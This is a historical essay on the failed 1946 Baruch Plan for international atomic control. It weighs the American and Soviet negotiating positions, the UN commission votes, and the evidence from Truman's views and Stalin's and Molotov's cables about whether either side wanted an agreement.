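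The scholar Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought the Soviet proposal "really constituted no plan at all", only a few principles and a suggestion about committees, and he considered its vagueness about control deliberate. That reasonably describes what Gromyko proposed in June. The Baruch Plan was also an outline, but it had the consultants' detailed scheme behind it.

Gromyko argued to the UN Security Council in 1948 that the ban should come first because the only purpose of control was to stop countries from making and using atomic weapons. Until they had agreed to a ban, inspectors would have nothing to enforce. His opponents objected that a country could sign the ban and then cheat. Gromyko answered that the same was true of any treaty, and that countries could not have normal relations without treaties. But breaking an ordinary treaty rarely gives the cheat a decisive military advantage,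 while a country that secretly kept or built a few atomic bombs could threaten a rival that had destroyed its own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | The Authority runs the mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants and has "dominion" over ores, but others may run mines | No international ownership |
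| **Inspection** | Large-scale only for raw materials, with regular visits to licensed reactors | Also covers national and private mines, with guaranteed access for the Authority's staff | A committee studies ways to ensure that countries keep the ban |
| **When the bombs go** | No date; the United States stops production "at some stage" | No date; after the control system is working and penalties exist | Within three months of the treaty's taking effect |
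| **Enforcement** | No penalties; other countries have time to react | The treaty fixes penalties for five offences | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| **Veto** | Left open | Does not protect violators | Kept in full |

### From June to December 1946

The UNAEC divided its work among four committees. The main argument took place in Committee Two, which dealt with the plan of control. Gromyko told the committee in July that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He objected that the inspection Baruch wanted violated national sovereignty, and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

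When other delegates pressed Gromyko to explain his plan, he held to the principle that nations would punish violators within their own borders. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from late July, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied with a history of failed weapons bans, including the prohibition on poisoning wells. *Atomic Energy Control*, a report of 31 July, records Gromyko's further explanation that the Soviet plan assumed the Security Council would act against violations and impose sanctions if necessary. This added an international penalty to the national ones, but he insisted on keeping the veto, so any permanent member could have blocked sanctions against itself.

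Committee Two then stopped to wait for a technical report. The UNAEC's scientists, who had agreed to leave politics out, delivered it on 2 October. They found no scientific reason to suppose that effective control was technically impossible. Most of their information came from two American publications, the Smyth and Acheson-Lilienthal reports, and the Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information was limited and incomplete. The scientists identified the points between mine and bomb that needed safeguards, but did not recommend particular methods. Their agreement was limited to technical questions and did not cover the order of steps, the penalties or the veto.

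Molotov took the dispute to the General Assembly on 29 October. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he condemned the American plan as a device for keeping the atomic monopoly. He warned that one side's atomic bombs might be met by atomic bombs "and perhaps something else" from the other. He also proposed a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as its most important task.

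The Americans attacked this proposal because it did not mention international control. In November, with Stalin's approval, Molotov added a call for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. He also accepted that these bodies could do their daily work without a veto. This was a change, at least on paper, since in July Gromyko had dismissed inspection as overrated. The Department of Energy's historians nonetheless write that neither side showed the least inclination to change its position in these six months. The Soviet government did still want the ban first and a veto over punishment.

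On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments that included most of the wording Molotov had asked for. It urged the Security Council to speed up its work on keeping atomic weapons out of national forces. The Wilson Center attributes the vote to the Assembly's First Committee, but Gromyko's 1948 speech and an Australian cable from the time both cite it as a resolution of the Assembly itself. Gromyko treated the resolution as an instruction to ban atomic weapons first, while the American delegation thought it left atomic energy to the UNAEC, where the United States had majority support.

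### The vote of 30 December

The UNAEC had decided in November to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. On 5 December Baruch submitted the findings and recommendations he wanted in the report and began to press for a vote. He accepted that any system of control had to include an agreement outlawing atomic weapons. But he maintained that a ban alone could not ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, according to the text Gromyko cabled to Moscow, which the Wilson Center (1946) has published in translation. On 17 December Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate, saying he needed more time to study the proposals. Ten days later a working committee approved the draft report and left the clause on the veto to the full commission.

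The full commission met at Lake Success, outside New York, on 30 December. Gromyko spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), in a cable sent home that evening, listed his three main objections:

- the report did not place the control system specifically under the Security Council;
- its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the UN Charter;
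- a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should come first.

He proposed going through Baruch's text of 5 December item by item. The Australian delegate complained that this would discard six months of work and return the commission to where it had stood in June. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much the twelve members agreed on, but then dropped the idea. After lunch Baruch asked the commission to adopt the report. At 3:27 p.m. ten members voted in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the New York Herald Tribune, lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands.

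This vote took place in the UNAEC, although some later accounts place it in the Security Council. The newspaper report and the cable both show this, and Baruch's motion asked for the report "to be submitted to the Security Council". Canada also voted, and it sat on the commission but not on the Council. The Department of Energy's history gives the date as 31 December, which is when the commission sent its report to the Council. Because the vote was in the commission, the Soviet Union did not veto the plan in December 1946 but declined to support a set of non-binding recommendations.

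The abstention made the result look more hopeful than it was. Kihss called the veto over punishments the only major point of disagreement, and TIME's *Atomic Diplomacy* called Baruch "enormously effective". This optimism had some basis, since Gromyko had told the meeting that inspectors should work under their own rules and decide by majority where appropriate. But he had also repeated his demand for a separate ban, and the report made the ban part of a single treaty covering everything. Under that treaty the Authority would manage the plants that made fissionable material, an arrangement the Soviet government had rejected in July.

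### How the talks ended

Baruch and his team resigned within days. He argued that the same person should represent the United States on both the commission and the Security Council, where former senator Warren Austin was about to take over. In the Truman Library's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative* (1947), Truman wrote that he had been reluctant at first but had come to agree.

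The UN Security Council was discussing the report by February 1947 but failed to agree, and in March it sent the question back to the UNAEC. The commission rejected twelve Soviet amendments and in September adopted a second report, which described the American-backed scheme in more detail. Ten members again voted in favour and Poland abstained, but this time the Soviet Union voted against. The Council was busy with Palestine and the dispute between India and Pakistan, and did not take up the report.

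By then some of the Americans who had worked on the plan wanted to leave the talks, but allied governments advised against it. George Marshall, who had succeeded Byrnes as Secretary of State, told colleagues that the United States should not break off negotiations until it knew what it would do next, according to minutes published by the Department of State.

In May 1948 the commission declared an impasse in its third report and asked to end its work. When the Security Council considered the report in June, Gromyko described the Baruch Plan as an international trust that American financial and industrial monopolies would control. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution approving the commission's three reports. People sometimes mistake a vote held a year and a half earlier for a veto. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and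 insisted that the commission carry on. The Assembly's resolution was not binding, and the talks made no further progress. The Assembly agreed to suspend them in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

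## Was the United States willing to give up its monopoly?

When Baruch resigned in January 1947, Truman wrote to him that the vote of ten to nothing was a tribute to "the fairness of our proposal". But the Soviet Union had abstained, and the plan was useless without its agreement. Truman's satisfaction is easier to understand if his government by then cared more about winning the argument than about getting a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control by mid-1946, at about the time Baruch made his speech, and negotiated after that only for propaganda.

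### The case against Washington

In 1972 the foreword to Wu's study for Congress called the plan "an early, serious attempt" to control atomic weapons. By then a school of revisionist historians had begun to blame American policy for much of the Cold War. In his 1975 article *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, Barton Bernstein traced the new interest in the bomb's role in diplomacy to Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy*, published ten years earlier. Historians who blame Washington for the plan's failure in 1946 disagree about what the Americans were trying to do.

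The harshest view is that the Americans did not mean the offer. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) for the claim that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They also cite Maddock for a milder claim, that Baruch and his associates believed the plan was the best the United States could offer and did not try harder because they could accept having no deal. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a plan Baruch believed was the best possible offer would not be simply propaganda. Maddock's larger subject is the American belief that some countries cannot be trusted with the bomb. In an interview with Sirvent (2018), in *BAR Book Forum*, he described a long history of American assumptions that a country's racial, ethnic or religious make-up could leave its leaders unfit to handle nuclear weapons.

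Bernstein's own account of the negotiations, "The Quest for Security" (1974), is more even-handed. It argues that neither government was prepared in 1945 or 1946 to take the risks the other required. On this view, the Americans meant what they proposed but would not go far enough to make it acceptable. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Bernstein, among other historians, for the judgement that the people who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed it could work.

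Larry Gerber, in "The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War" (1982), treated the plan as part of a wider American effort to build a liberal world order under American leadership. An American could sincerely want international control on those terms and still be asking the Soviet Union to join a system the United States would dominate. Gregg Herken focused more on bargaining power. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Winning Weapon* (The Portobello Bookshop), American diplomats tried to turn the bomb into an absolute advantage in negotiations with Moscow, and the policy "failed utterly" in the Berlin crisis of 1948.

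Whether 1946 was a missed opportunity depends partly on Baruch's intentions. If he designed the plan to fail, Washington could have chosen to offer something better. If he and his colleagues sincerely believed they could offer no more, another negotiator would have faced the same fears and the same Senate.

There is plenty of evidence that the Americans made agreement harder than it had to be. In February 1946 scholars at Yale circulated a draft study (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues 1946, in *Atomic Power and World Order*). It warned that no control plan could win general acceptance if it removed the great powers' veto. Four months later Baruch proposed removing the veto for atomic violations. Zaidi and Dafoe think this change probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. They also describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in Baruch's stages.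 The United States would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have walked away partway through. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, criticized this feature at the time.

Baruch's team also paid close attention to the newspapers. They did not want to openly reject Gromyko's counterproposal so soon after he made it, so they leaked stories from "anonymous but reliable sources" that the American delegation could not accept it. By September, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch had become obsessed with even the smallest shifts in public support for his proposals.

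### Seven bombs and two tests

The United States had about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946. It had fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, according to figures that Zaidi and Dafoe collect. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that the air force would need 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The army kept the size of the stockpile so secret that planners had little idea of it from 1945 to 1947. None of the bombers' planned bases had the pits needed to load the weapons.

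These numbers fit Herken's picture, in which officials relied on the bomb while having very few, better than the view that Washington spent 1946 building a great arsenal while pretending to negotiate. Most of the stockpile's growth came after 1946, when the talks continued only as a formality. Giving up seven bombs would also have been a fairly small sacrifice. The factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the knowledge of how to run them mattered more, and both American plans let the factories go on making bombs until late in the process.

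The tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific are harder to excuse. On 1 and 25 July 1946 the United States exploded two bombs there to see how they would affect a fleet of warships. The first went off 17 days after Baruch offered to give the weapon up. The armed forces had planned the tests before he was appointed, and neither side's proposal forbade testing before there was a treaty. But waiting would have done the bomb programme little harm, because the tests did not try out a new design. The first tests of new designs since 1945 took place at Eniwetok Atoll in the spring of 1948, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025). One of them released nearly twice as much energy as the original bomb.

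The atomic tests at Bikini can be explained without a plot. The armed forces wanted to know whether ships could survive an atomic attack, and Truman did not think the talks important enough to delay the tests. That decision is still evidence about his priorities. The tests took place in the same month that Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American plan.

### The uranium purchases and the twenty-year forecast

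While American diplomats were proposing to put the world's uranium under an international authority, General Groves was trying to buy it up for the United States and its allies. He worked through the Combined Development Trust, which the American and British governments had set up during the war. In a September 1944 report, he predicted that the Trust could control 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. In December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output and 65 per cent of its thorium supply. A month later he joined Acheson's committee, whose consultants would recommend handing all such ore to the Authority.

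A cautious government might have continued the purchases as insurance until it had a treaty, so they do not prove that the offer was false. They did more damage by making Groves confident that the United States could delay or stop the Soviet programme by cornering its fuel. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this belief appears to have been an important reason for his forecast that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. He did not give this reason, because he regarded the purchases as a state secret, so others could not examine it. The reason was weak because the 97 per cent was a share of what mines were producing in 1945, which was a poor guide to how much uranium was still in the ground or who would find it.

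Other officials doubted that a country with the Soviet Union's war damage could afford a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by Carl Shulman, based on a rough estimate of Soviet national output in 1946, that copying the whole Manhattan Project would have taken about 7 per cent of one year's output. That would have been a heavy burden for a country short of food, but a possible one.

Bush and Conant had forecast a Soviet bomb within about four years, but they and the physicist Leo Szilard had little chance to argue the point with Groves. The project's secrecy rules confined each group to its own information, and Groves could answer critics by pointing out how much they did not know. Truman accepted Groves's view. In early 1946 he believed the monopoly would last, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute directly to Groves's influence. In a Texas National Security Review roundtable on a history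 of American atomic intelligence, Gallagher suggests that officials may have lost early chances to control the arms race by pushing scientists out of policymaking after the war.

The longer Americans expected their monopoly to last, the less reason they had to compromise. Someone who expected a Soviet bomb by 1949 could see the sense in trading a short-lived advantage for imperfect controls, while someone who expected it in 1965 could hold out for very good controls and lose little if the talks failed. Baruch and his associates expected the United States to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades, so they preferred having no agreement to offering more. That preference was sensible given Groves's forecast, but the forecast was wrong by about sixteen years.

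Poor forecasting therefore explains much of what the revisionists attribute to bad faith, but not all of it, because the better forecast was available inside the government from 1944 and several of its supporters had easy access to senior officials. Truman, Attlee and King had also declared in November 1945 that no nation could keep a monopoly, though Truman could believe this and still think there was no hurry.

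### The spy scandal

In February 1946, while Acheson's consultants were working on their report, the columnist Drew Pearson revealed that a spy ring connected with the Soviet embassy in Ottawa had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that the news changed which policies Truman could risk. According to a 2009 review of the book in *Times Higher Education*, it had become "political suicide" for him to consider any scheme that meant trusting the Soviet Union while giving up the monopoly. The reviewer therefore concludes that the Baruch Plan was "preordained to fail."

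According to Paul Carew, a retired Defense Department official who also reviewed the book, Craig and Radchenko go further and argue that Truman appointed Baruch, on Byrnes's advice, to sink the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals. In their account, this was a clever political solution for Truman, who had tacitly supported international control and now faced an angry public. Craig and Radchenko suspect that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover leaked the story to Pearson because he opposed sharing atomic secrets. Groves is another suspect, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that he later played down the importance of the spying.

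In Washington, the scandal strengthened support for a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in the American atomic programme, and Truman, who had been expected to favour civilian control, declined to back it. Some scientists became less willing to speak up for international control when they heard rumours that a congressional committee was about to investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge.

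But Truman was already constrained before the scandal. In surveys of September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought that other countries would soon have it. Byrnes angered powerful senators that December by leaving them out of his plans for the Moscow meeting, and they worked against him. Even after the scandal, the hawks did not win on every issue, since Congress chose civilian control of atomic energy in August 1946.

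The claim that Truman chose Baruch in order to sink the report is the weakest part of the argument. Carew complains that Craig and Radchenko too often fill gaps in the documents with speculation. The simpler explanation, also given in American Scientist, is that Truman needed the Senate's support, so even a president who badly wanted a treaty had good reason to pick Baruch. The appointment fits either motive, and Truman may not have had a clear one. The scandal made it politically harder to overrule Baruch later, when his terms turned out to be harsher than the consultants'.

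### What Truman wanted

Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the latest full account of Truman's own views, is more favourable to him. Wellerstein argues that Truman was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century. He thinks Truman hoped governments would outlaw nuclear weapons in his lifetime, but that politics at home and abroad left him little room to pursue this.

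In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, the historian Alex Wellerstein says it is more likely than not that Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base. On this account, Truman learned that it was a city only on 8 August 1945, two days after the attack, and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered the bombing to stop and told his cabinet of his horror at killing "all those kids". Wellerstein sees this as Truman's first properly informed decision about the bomb, and believes the shock shaped his policy for the rest of his presidency. Truman came to hope that neither an arms race nor a Cold War was inevitable. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, this hope did not depend on a belief that the Soviets could never build a bomb.

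Much of the best evidence for Truman's feelings comes from the diary of Lilienthal, who by 1948 headed the civilian commission that held the bombs. At a meeting that July, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to hand the whole stockpile to the armed forces. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that it wiped out women and children. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused. Lilienthal argued against Forrestal at the meeting and clearly enjoyed winning, but Truman's decision is a matter of record.

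This shows that Truman did not want to use the bomb and did not want generals to control it. It is much weaker evidence that he would have given it up. In May 1948, after hearing about the Eniwetok tests, he said that he disliked the whole business, but that "until we are sure about peace, there's nothing else to do". He also remarked that if Stalin could see one of the explosions, there would not be another war. He evidently hated the weapon but thought it kept the peace, which was close to Baruch's position that safety had to come before disarmament. The talks had failed by then, so we cannot be sure from these remarks exactly what Truman would have accepted in 1946. But no record from that year shows him asking Baruch for softer terms, and in June he publicly endorsed every provision of the plan.

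Ross reports that Wellerstein treats Baruch's appointment and Truman's support for atomic testing as "missteps", made largely under anti-communist pressure at home. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, another review of the book, John Lauder reads it as showing that Truman tended to make small decisions and then found that the bureaucracy, domestic politics and fear of the Soviet Union had led to results he had not intended. This seems a fair description of 1946. Truman let Byrnes start a study, let Baruch rewrite the result and then stood by Baruch, but he never had to decide how much risk the United States should run for an agreement. In an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein said that he tries to mark where he is making an interpretive leap and does not think his work is the last word on any topic.

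### The American reply

Defenders of the plan can point out that it was supposed to end with the elimination of the entire American stockpile (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union had no bombs to give up. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) counts the proposals of 1946 as one of only two occasions when American leaders seem to have seriously considered abolishing nuclear weapons, the other being after the Cold War.

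The United States was also cutting the conventional forces it would need to defend Europe without the bomb. They shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million by mid-1947, while the Soviet army remained in eastern Europe. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives this as a reason why Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. The American services disagreed about how much the bomb could do, but none of them wanted to face the Soviet army without it. The army expected it to slow a Soviet advance, the navy thought it would be central to stopping one, and the air force came to see it as a knockout blow.

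The American promise to give up the monopoly is a good answer to the charge that the United States asked for everything and offered nothing, but a weaker answer to the charge that it did not expect to have to deliver. A government can easily make a generous promise if it thinks it will never have to keep it, and this one had no date and depended on the Senate. Still, the plan would have been reckless as a pure trick, because Baruch could not be certain that Stalin would refuse. If Stalin had accepted in public, Truman would have had to go ahead or explain to the world why not, and the early stages would have required him to release scientific information that his own officials wanted to keep. The Americans protected themselves against that risk by putting the largest concessions last, which suggests that they would have accepted a deal on their own terms but did not much mind failing to get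 one.

### Who was willing, and until when

American officials were never united on sharing control. After Stimson proposed an approach to Moscow in September 1945, members of the cabinet sent Truman their opinions in writing. Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, doubted that Russia could build a bomb and saw no obligation to reveal atomic secrets even to allies, according to the summary of his letter in Nonproarchive's *Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). The Attorney General opposed sharing information with Russia and suggested that Truman ask Congress to take up the issue, according to Nonproarchive's summary of his reply. Wallace agreed with Stimson. Nonproarchive's summary of his letter says he argued that no substantial scientific secret was stopping other countries from making bombs and that a free exchange of science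 could lay the foundation for international control. Anderson and Wallace therefore disagreed partly about a question of fact, which was whether the United States had a secret worth keeping.

Byrnes moved towards international control that autumn because he had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and found that it did not. In November Bush gave him a staged plan that ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. The version that State Department officials prepared for Moscow in December was more flexible, since it allowed each stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a crucial change. It would have made it harder for either side to stall by insisting that the other had not finished its part. Baruch proposed nothing as accommodating in his speech six months later.

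Groves, by contrast, wrote in an analysis for Congress in January 1946 that the United States had to choose between an enforceable agreement outlawing atomic weapons and "exclusive supremacy" for itself and its dependable allies. If there were to be atomic weapons in the world, he wrote, America's must be "the best, the biggest and the most". He could serve on Acheson's committee in good conscience because he did not object to control if it was certain to work, though he did not think the alternative was very bad.

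Acheson and the consultants thought the United States was willing to give up its monopoly, and they were the group inside the government most committed to international control. James Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, presents Acheson as the leader of the effort and believes that if he had succeeded there might have been no Cold War. This overstates what one official could have done. Acheson's influence over the plan fell sharply once Baruch took it over, and even Acheson's own committee had refused to promise that bomb production would stop when the Authority opened.

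Public support was no firmer. In October 1945 only 17 per cent of Americans in one poll favoured control through the UN Security Council, but 67 per cent wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs as weapons. More people supported a promise than supported the machinery needed to enforce it. That preference was close to what Gromyko later proposed and the opposite of what Washington demanded.

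The best period for an American offer was therefore short, from about November 1945 to February 1946. Byrnes was interested, Truman was open to persuasion, and Baruch did not yet control the terms. By mid-1946, Soviet pressure on Turkey and other disputes had convinced Truman that concessions would not work, and he had lost interest. Some of the scientists held out longer, but by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer had given up. He met Frederick Osborn, who had taken over the American side of the UNAEC talks, to ask that the United States withdraw.

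No American with the power to decide appears to have been ready, at any point in those two years, to give up the bombs before controls were working. Several were ready to do so afterwards, and for a few months they might have won the State Department's approval for a better offer than Baruch's, though perhaps not the Senate's. American choices therefore made agreement less likely, and Baruch's terms reduced the chances further. But these choices prevented a treaty only if Stalin would have signed one on better terms.

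## Would Stalin have accepted any agreement?

Most historians who have studied the Soviet side think Stalin would have refused any agreement that stopped him from building a bomb. They point to the crash programme he ordered in August 1945 and to a few cables in which he and Molotov prepared for the UN debates of late 1946. One of those cables is also the best private evidence against their view, because in it Stalin approved permanent international inspection. In 1947 and 1948 his diplomats also offered terms closer to the American position than Gromyko's first plan had been.

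### The case that he would have refused

David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is a standard history of the Soviet project, reviewed the cables in a 2020 essay for the Wilson Center. He found that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to the Soviet position at the UN, but warned that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. In his account, Stalin was set on building a bomb and also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Attacking Baruch's plan while offering a coherent alternative served the second aim whether or not anyone accepted the alternative.

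Craig and Radchenko blame both governments for the failure. According to a summary of their book on the Rising Powers Initiative website, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against Russia and "would stop at nothing" to build his own. In *The Nuclear Age*, a review of the book, Bischof (2010) writes that Stalin did listen to Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign minister and relative moderate, and made concessions on international control, but Craig and Radchenko think he was only feigning a "semblance of cooperation". He gave up little by agreeing to negotiate through the United Nations, because he could halt the process there with his veto.

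The reviewer in Times Higher Education drew a harsher conclusion from the same book. In Washington, Stimson had argued for approaching the Soviet Union early, but the reviewer wrote that "there were no Henry Stimsons in Moscow". In the reviewer's view, the Soviet Union would have refused any form of control that meant surrendering atomic weapons to an international authority, whatever tactics the Americans used.

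Vladislav Zubok and John Lewis Gaddis support this view with broader arguments about Stalin. In *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996), Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov described his foreign policy as a "revolutionary-imperial paradigm", a mixture of communist belief and traditional Russian expansionism. Both would have given him reason to oppose letting foreigners own Soviet uranium and run Soviet reactors. Gaddis concluded in *We Now Know* (1997) that a cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin ran the Soviet Union. This does not settle whether Stalin would have accepted an atomic agreement, since Moscow and Washington later signed several nuclear treaties while the Cold War continued. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books also cautioned that the stress in Gaddis's title should fall on "now", because historians may change their views as they learn more.

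### The bomb project and the spies

Soviet spies reported British interest in an atomic bomb as early as 1941. Stalin's government ordered work on uranium in September 1942 and expanded it in 1943, but the project stayed small until Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree that created a Special Committee to build the bomb, under Lavrentii Beria, the head of his secret police. According to Bischof, the bomb became Stalin's "problem No. 1", and he committed unprecedented resources to it.

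In an interview for American Experience, *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway said that Stalin and the leadership saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against the Soviet Union. British intelligence officers, who had no access to the Kremlin, reached a similar view in March 1946. Their *Report of Joint Intelligence Sub Committee* said that Soviet leaders had been striving for security since 1917 and had seemed close to attaining it in late 1944. The bomb then appeared as a new threat to that security.

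Stalin signed the decree almost three months before Truman, Attlee and King offered to negotiate and almost ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused the Soviet project. But the decree does not prove that Stalin would never have traded the project away, any more than Groves's uranium purchases prove that the American offer was insincere.

Soviet scientists kept working throughout the talks and started their first reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the UNAEC voted on Baruch's report. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the American embassy had noticed that the Soviets never expressed any intention of abandoning their "own gigantic atomic research project".

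Espionage also reduced the value of the knowledge the United States offered to release in stages. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Spies could not supply the uranium ore and factories Stalin still needed, but he did not need a treaty to learn how the Americans had built their bomb. He therefore had less to lose by refusing than Acheson's committee assumed when it worried about how much each stage would reveal.

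### Skobeltsyn's letter

The physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, one of the scientific advisers to the Soviet delegation to the UNAEC, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October 1946 to complain that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification and control, and he urged a more active stance.

He had grounds for the complaint. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946) reports that at the end of July Gromyko told the commission that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated" and that cooperation among nations was the only guarantee. The Americans could therefore present themselves as the only side that cared whether countries kept their promises.

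Skobeltsyn wrote to Beria because Beria's Special Committee, which was building the bomb, apparently also helped instruct the diplomats who were proposing to ban it. Any Soviet concession on inspection would have needed approval from the officials who had the most to hide from inspectors.

On 28 October, Stalin told an American journalist, Hugh Baillie, that "strict international control was necessary". Holloway presumes this was no coincidence, but he infers the link from the timing. The letter is good evidence that an adviser close to the talks thought Moscow was losing the argument and felt able to tell his superiors, but poor evidence that he or they wanted a treaty. A delegation can become more active by finding a better reply to its critics as well as by making a better offer.

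### The cables of autumn 1946

Molotov spent that autumn in New York while Stalin was on holiday in Sochi, so they had to write down matters they would normally have discussed in person. Molotov's first outline for the General Assembly, in *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), had four points, none about inspection, and Stalin agreed to them.

Eleven days later Molotov asked to add a fifth point, calling for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", which he proposed publicly later in November. He wrote in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946) that he wanted the addition because the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan for lacking international control. He did not argue that inspection would make the Soviet Union safer, but he reminded Stalin that earlier Soviet disarmament drafts had included permanent control commissions.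 He also admitted that Moscow would have to submit more specific proposals if the Assembly adopted the point.

In his reply of 9 November, *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946), Stalin agreed to control and inspection but wanted to separate atomic weapons from other arms. He wrote that control of an atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of ordinary arms should end once countries had made their reductions, because after that it was "not to our advantage". Another translation, Stalin's *Telegram of the President of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (1946), has "permanent" instead of "constant", but the distinction is the same.

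In a secret cable to his foreign minister, Stalin considered which kind of inspection would hurt the Soviet Union, and he did not object to permanent inspection of an atomic ban. Because he had no audience to impress in a secret cable, this is evidence against the view that he ruled out all inspection on principle.

A plausible explanation is that inspecting armies would have exposed Soviet strength, while inspecting an atomic ban would at first have fallen mainly on the Americans. In 1946 the United States had the atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had the large army. Stalin also approved only a principle, and neither cable specified where inspectors could go, who would employ them or what would happen if a government turned them away. The translator points out that the Russian word *kontrol'* can mean no more than monitoring.

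In the same cable Stalin suggested adding the Americans' own proposal on inspection to the Soviet plan, so that the combined plan could pass as a "Russian-American proposal". He left the decision to Molotov. The suggestion could mean that he wanted to lead the disarmament talks jointly with Washington, or equally that he wanted to deflect American criticism without conceding anything.

The later cables favour the more cynical reading. On 25 November Molotov sent a new draft with two commissions, a temporary one for ordinary arms and a permanent one for the atomic ban. In *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), he proposed cutting the words that revealed the ordinary arms commission would be temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticize. He wrote that they could raise this later in the Security Council, since "we are not tying our hands". Stalin's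 whole answer, in *Incoming Cable No. 2151, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946), was "I agree". The exchange shows that both men were treating the text partly as a debating position, though the deception concerned ordinary arms and so does not prove that the atomic offer was false.

In early December 1946, Molotov and Stalin discussed the veto. An American newspaper had reported that each great power could refuse to sign a disarmament treaty but could not use a veto to escape one it had signed. Molotov told Stalin in *Cable Nos. 512-515, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946) that this was acceptable, but he added "if such a convention becomes a fact at all", which suggests that he doubted there would ever be a treaty. He was also writing about arms reduction in general, and he did not say that the Soviet Union would meet Baruch's demand to give up its veto over sanctions for atomic violations.

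Molotov wanted to insert another clause that would have undone an Assembly committee's decision asking countries to report the troops on their own soil by 1 January 1947. Stalin advised against it in *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946). He did not object to the aim, but he thought the clause was "too transparent" and would fail, and he did not want to give the other side an easy victory.

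In the same weeks, Molotov was also negotiating peace treaties with Germany's former allies, and Stalin clearly wanted an agreement there. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, a study of their correspondence translated by Zubok, quotes Stalin's advice of 26 November to "make all possible concessions to Byrnes". In June, when Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed the port of Trieste, Stalin had sent Molotov a series of fallback positions to use if the Western powers refused the first. The published atomic cables contain no comparable instructions. They cover wording and how an offer will look, but not what the Soviet Union would give up to get a treaty.

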